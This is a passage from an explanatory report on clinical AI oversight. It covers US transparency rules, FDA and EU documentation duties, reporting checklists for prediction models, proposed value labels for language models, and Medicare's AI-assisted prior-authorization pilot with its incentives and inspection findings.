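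ONC is probably right that clinicians don't use the attributes at the bedside, since a nurse responding to a sepsis alert has no time to read about training data. ONC went further in the proposal, stating that there was no public evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" having used an attribute. But the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC published the proposal in December 2025. Hospitals also don't normally publish records of what their purchasing committees read, so we can't conclude much from the lack of public evidence.

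Most public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some argued that the attributes were really for the staff who buy and oversee software. Before the rule was final, Michael Craige, a company founder, made the same argument in *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, published in The Regulatory Review. Craige wanted ONC to keep the attributes and put them in a format that a hospital's systems could check automatically whenever a tool changed.

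California's attorney general began asking hospitals about their algorithms in August 2022. Many said they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were unbiased and generally could not see how the models worked. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. The California Department of Justice also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important.

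This is good evidence that hospitals need information from vendors, but weaker evidence that the attributes gave them what they needed. The state's inquiry began before the requirement existed, and people can call transparency important without opening a model's description. According to the letter, ONC should have improved the attributes if providers found them hard to use, which answers part of this objection. Adding the label definition would have been an obvious first improvement.

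Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and require new answers with every update. They should also ask for what the 31 attributes left out: the exact rule for what counts as a case, the time assigned to its onset, the full list of inputs, and the patients excluded from the test. A large hospital system may get all of this, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and so benefited more from a common federal requirement.

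### What American law still covers

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health care. In February 2026, the California Department of Justice said the nondiscrimination rule requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. Nonalgorithmic still treated the rule as a federal safeguard in November.

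This duty focuses on inputs, so it can miss a biased label. A hospital would have had to identify the cost-prediction tool because it used age and sex, though not race. But checking how the tool used age and sex would not have revealed that equally sick Black and White patients had different costs. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the tool, but someone has to find the bias first. California warns that losing the attributes will make it harder for hospitals to comply.

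The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts some decision support software if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A clinician might be able to see that a fast pulse and a high lactate raised a patient's score without learning that the model was trained on billing codes.

According to The Regulatory Review, much of the AI now entering hospitals falls outside FDA review, including models that hospitals build themselves. The FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI devices by the end of 2025, but an analysis of devices cleared through its most common route found that most public summaries lacked details on study design, sample size and patients' demographics. A hospital may learn little from the public record about how developers framed the problem, even if the FDA saw more.

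Guidance issued by California's attorney general in 2025 addresses the choice of target, at least indirectly. It lists uses of AI in health care that could break existing state law, including using predictions based on past insurance claims to decide who gets care, if this denies services to groups that have historically had poor access. The cost-prediction tool nearly fits that description. But the guidance applies to the result and doesn't require a developer to write down or defend its target in advance.

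### Written reasons in Europe and in journals

The European Union's AI Act is more direct. For high-risk AI systems that learn from data, Article 10 requires developers to manage their design choices, data labelling, and assumptions about what the data measure. Their technical documentation must also include the reasons for the main design choices and what the system is designed to optimise. Under these provisions, the developer of a tool like the cost model would have to write down the assumption that spending is a measure of need.

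Many medical devices that use AI will count as high-risk, but these duties did not yet apply to them in December 2026. The documentation is mainly for regulators and the organisations that assess products before sale, so a hospital may never see it. A developer could also give a poor reason, such as "We predicted spending because claims data record it reliably", which explains the choice without showing that spending is a good proxy.

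Medical journals have a similar requirement in TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on prediction models. Under the checklist, authors should define the outcome and its time horizon, explain why they chose that outcome and how they measured it, and report whether they assessed it consistently across social groups. If Epic had published a paper on version 1 that followed the checklist, readers would have known about the billing codes.

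PROBAST+AI (2025) is a companion tool that reviewers of such papers use to judge, among other things, the risk of bias in the outcome. The original PROBAST already had reviewers check whether a study excluded its predictors from the outcome definition. Version 1 would have raised a concern on this check because antibiotic orders were an input and could also set the time of onset.

Both tools apply to published research, so a vendor that sells a model without publishing a study can ignore them. A hospital could still ask the vendor to complete the outcome section of TRIPOD+AI.

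### Labels for a model's values

These rules barely cover the values behind a language model's advice. Isaac Kohane, who compared three models' choices with his own in the experiment on patient priority, led a 2026 *NEJM AI* paper that proposes "Values In the Model" labels. According to *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, the University of Minnesota's announcement of the paper, the labels would show what a tool prioritises, such as saving money, patient autonomy or aggressive treatment.

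Someone has to measure the model's leanings to produce such a label, possibly by using the dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues gave to models and physicians. But most models' exact rankings of the values were unstable in that study, so a label would be more trustworthy if it showed only large gaps between a model and a panel of doctors.

The prompt is another difficulty because it can change what a model recommends. GPT-4 gave opposite recommendations on growth hormone when prompted to answer as a doctor and as an insurer. The label would therefore need to describe how the product behaves with the instructions it runs on, and the vendor would need to repeat the measurements whenever it changed the model or those instructions.

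A sepsis model doesn't answer dilemmas, so its label would need different entries. The most useful might be the event it predicts and the number of false alarms that the hospital's threshold implies are worth accepting for one true alert.

### What inspection found in Medicare's pilot

An inspector can look at what a system did instead of relying on what its developer chose to disclose. In January 2026, for example, Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors there now need advance approval for certain procedures if they want assurance that Medicare will pay, and six private companies use AI to help review the requests.

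The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose procedures that it believes are often wasteful or of little value, such as some spinal steroid injections. It pays the companies a share of the savings. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care*, quotes the Government Accountability Office's finding that the pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim."

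This payment formula also relies on a proxy. CMS wants to prevent wasteful care, but it counts requests that never led to a payment. A patient who gives up on a procedure they needed counts the same as one who avoids a useless procedure. The main correction is that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but this doesn't help patients who don't appeal.

The companies can earn up to 20% of the savings, according to *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed to get CMS's records of the pilot. CMS also adjusts the pay for quality, but the records EFF obtained show that low scores reduce it by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a company refuses a $5,000 procedure and Medicare never pays for it. At the maximum rate, the company earns $1,000, or $900 after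 the largest quality penalty. It earns nothing if Medicare pays for the procedure.

Inspection found problems early, and CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. It told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. It told the Washington contractor that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. The companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed start, and one said that its technical problems had not affected clinical review.

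CMS did not announce these letters, according to Nonalgorithmic. EFF requested records in January and sued in March. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) report in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* that EFF published about 1,000 pages in September and over 800 more on October 27. The letters were in the second batch. News reports had described delays and technical failures by March, but CMS's warnings to the companies became public only about seven months after it sent them.

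The most widely repeated figures come from Texas, where 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review. The *Washington Post* reported them, and EFF cited that reporting in its complaint before CMS had released any records. Nonalgorithmic describes the 62% as the AI's own approvals and concludes that reviewers reversed more than half of what the AI had not approved. The arithmetic is right, since 22 of the remaining 38 percentage points is 58%, but PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes the 62% more cautiously as approvals on first submission.

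Some of those first submissions may simply have lacked paperwork. The chief medical officer of Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, expected approvals to rise as doctors learned what documents to send. It is also unclear how much the software decides. An engineer in Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* claims that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the technology plays little or no part, but the Government Accountability Office concluded that the pilot effectively gives the companies authority over some decisions.

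The 22-point gap therefore shows that review changed many outcomes, but it isn't an error rate for the AI. It also doesn't measure how often the software approved requests it should have denied. CMS requires a clinician to review every denial but not every approval, so review can only raise the approval rate. In Ohio, the contractor told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was, so a high approval rate there wouldn't reflect how well the AI judged requests.

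EFF also compares the Texas figures with those of private Medicare plans, which approved more than 92% of requests. That comparison is weak because WISeR covers only procedures that CMS already suspected were overused, so a lower approval rate could be appropriate.

A study in *JAMA* offers better evidence of the pilot's effect on care. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reports that spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% in the pilot states relative to other states in the first six months, and other targeted services by about 20%. Services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The pilot probably reduced the number of procedures, but these figures don't show how many of the procedures avoided were wasteful and how many were ones patients needed.

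The released records contain complaints from doctors whose patients waited in pain, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson notes that the letters don't show how individual patients fared. The lawsuit also hasn't established how the software works. EFF specifically asked for tests of accuracy and bias, but it still describes the algorithms and their training data as largely unknown.

CMS could measure the software's errors by recording its recommendation on each request before a reviewer sees it, and by keeping any documents that arrive later. Clinicians who don't know the recommendations could then judge a random sample of approvals and denials. They would first need to agree on what counts as a wasteful procedure.
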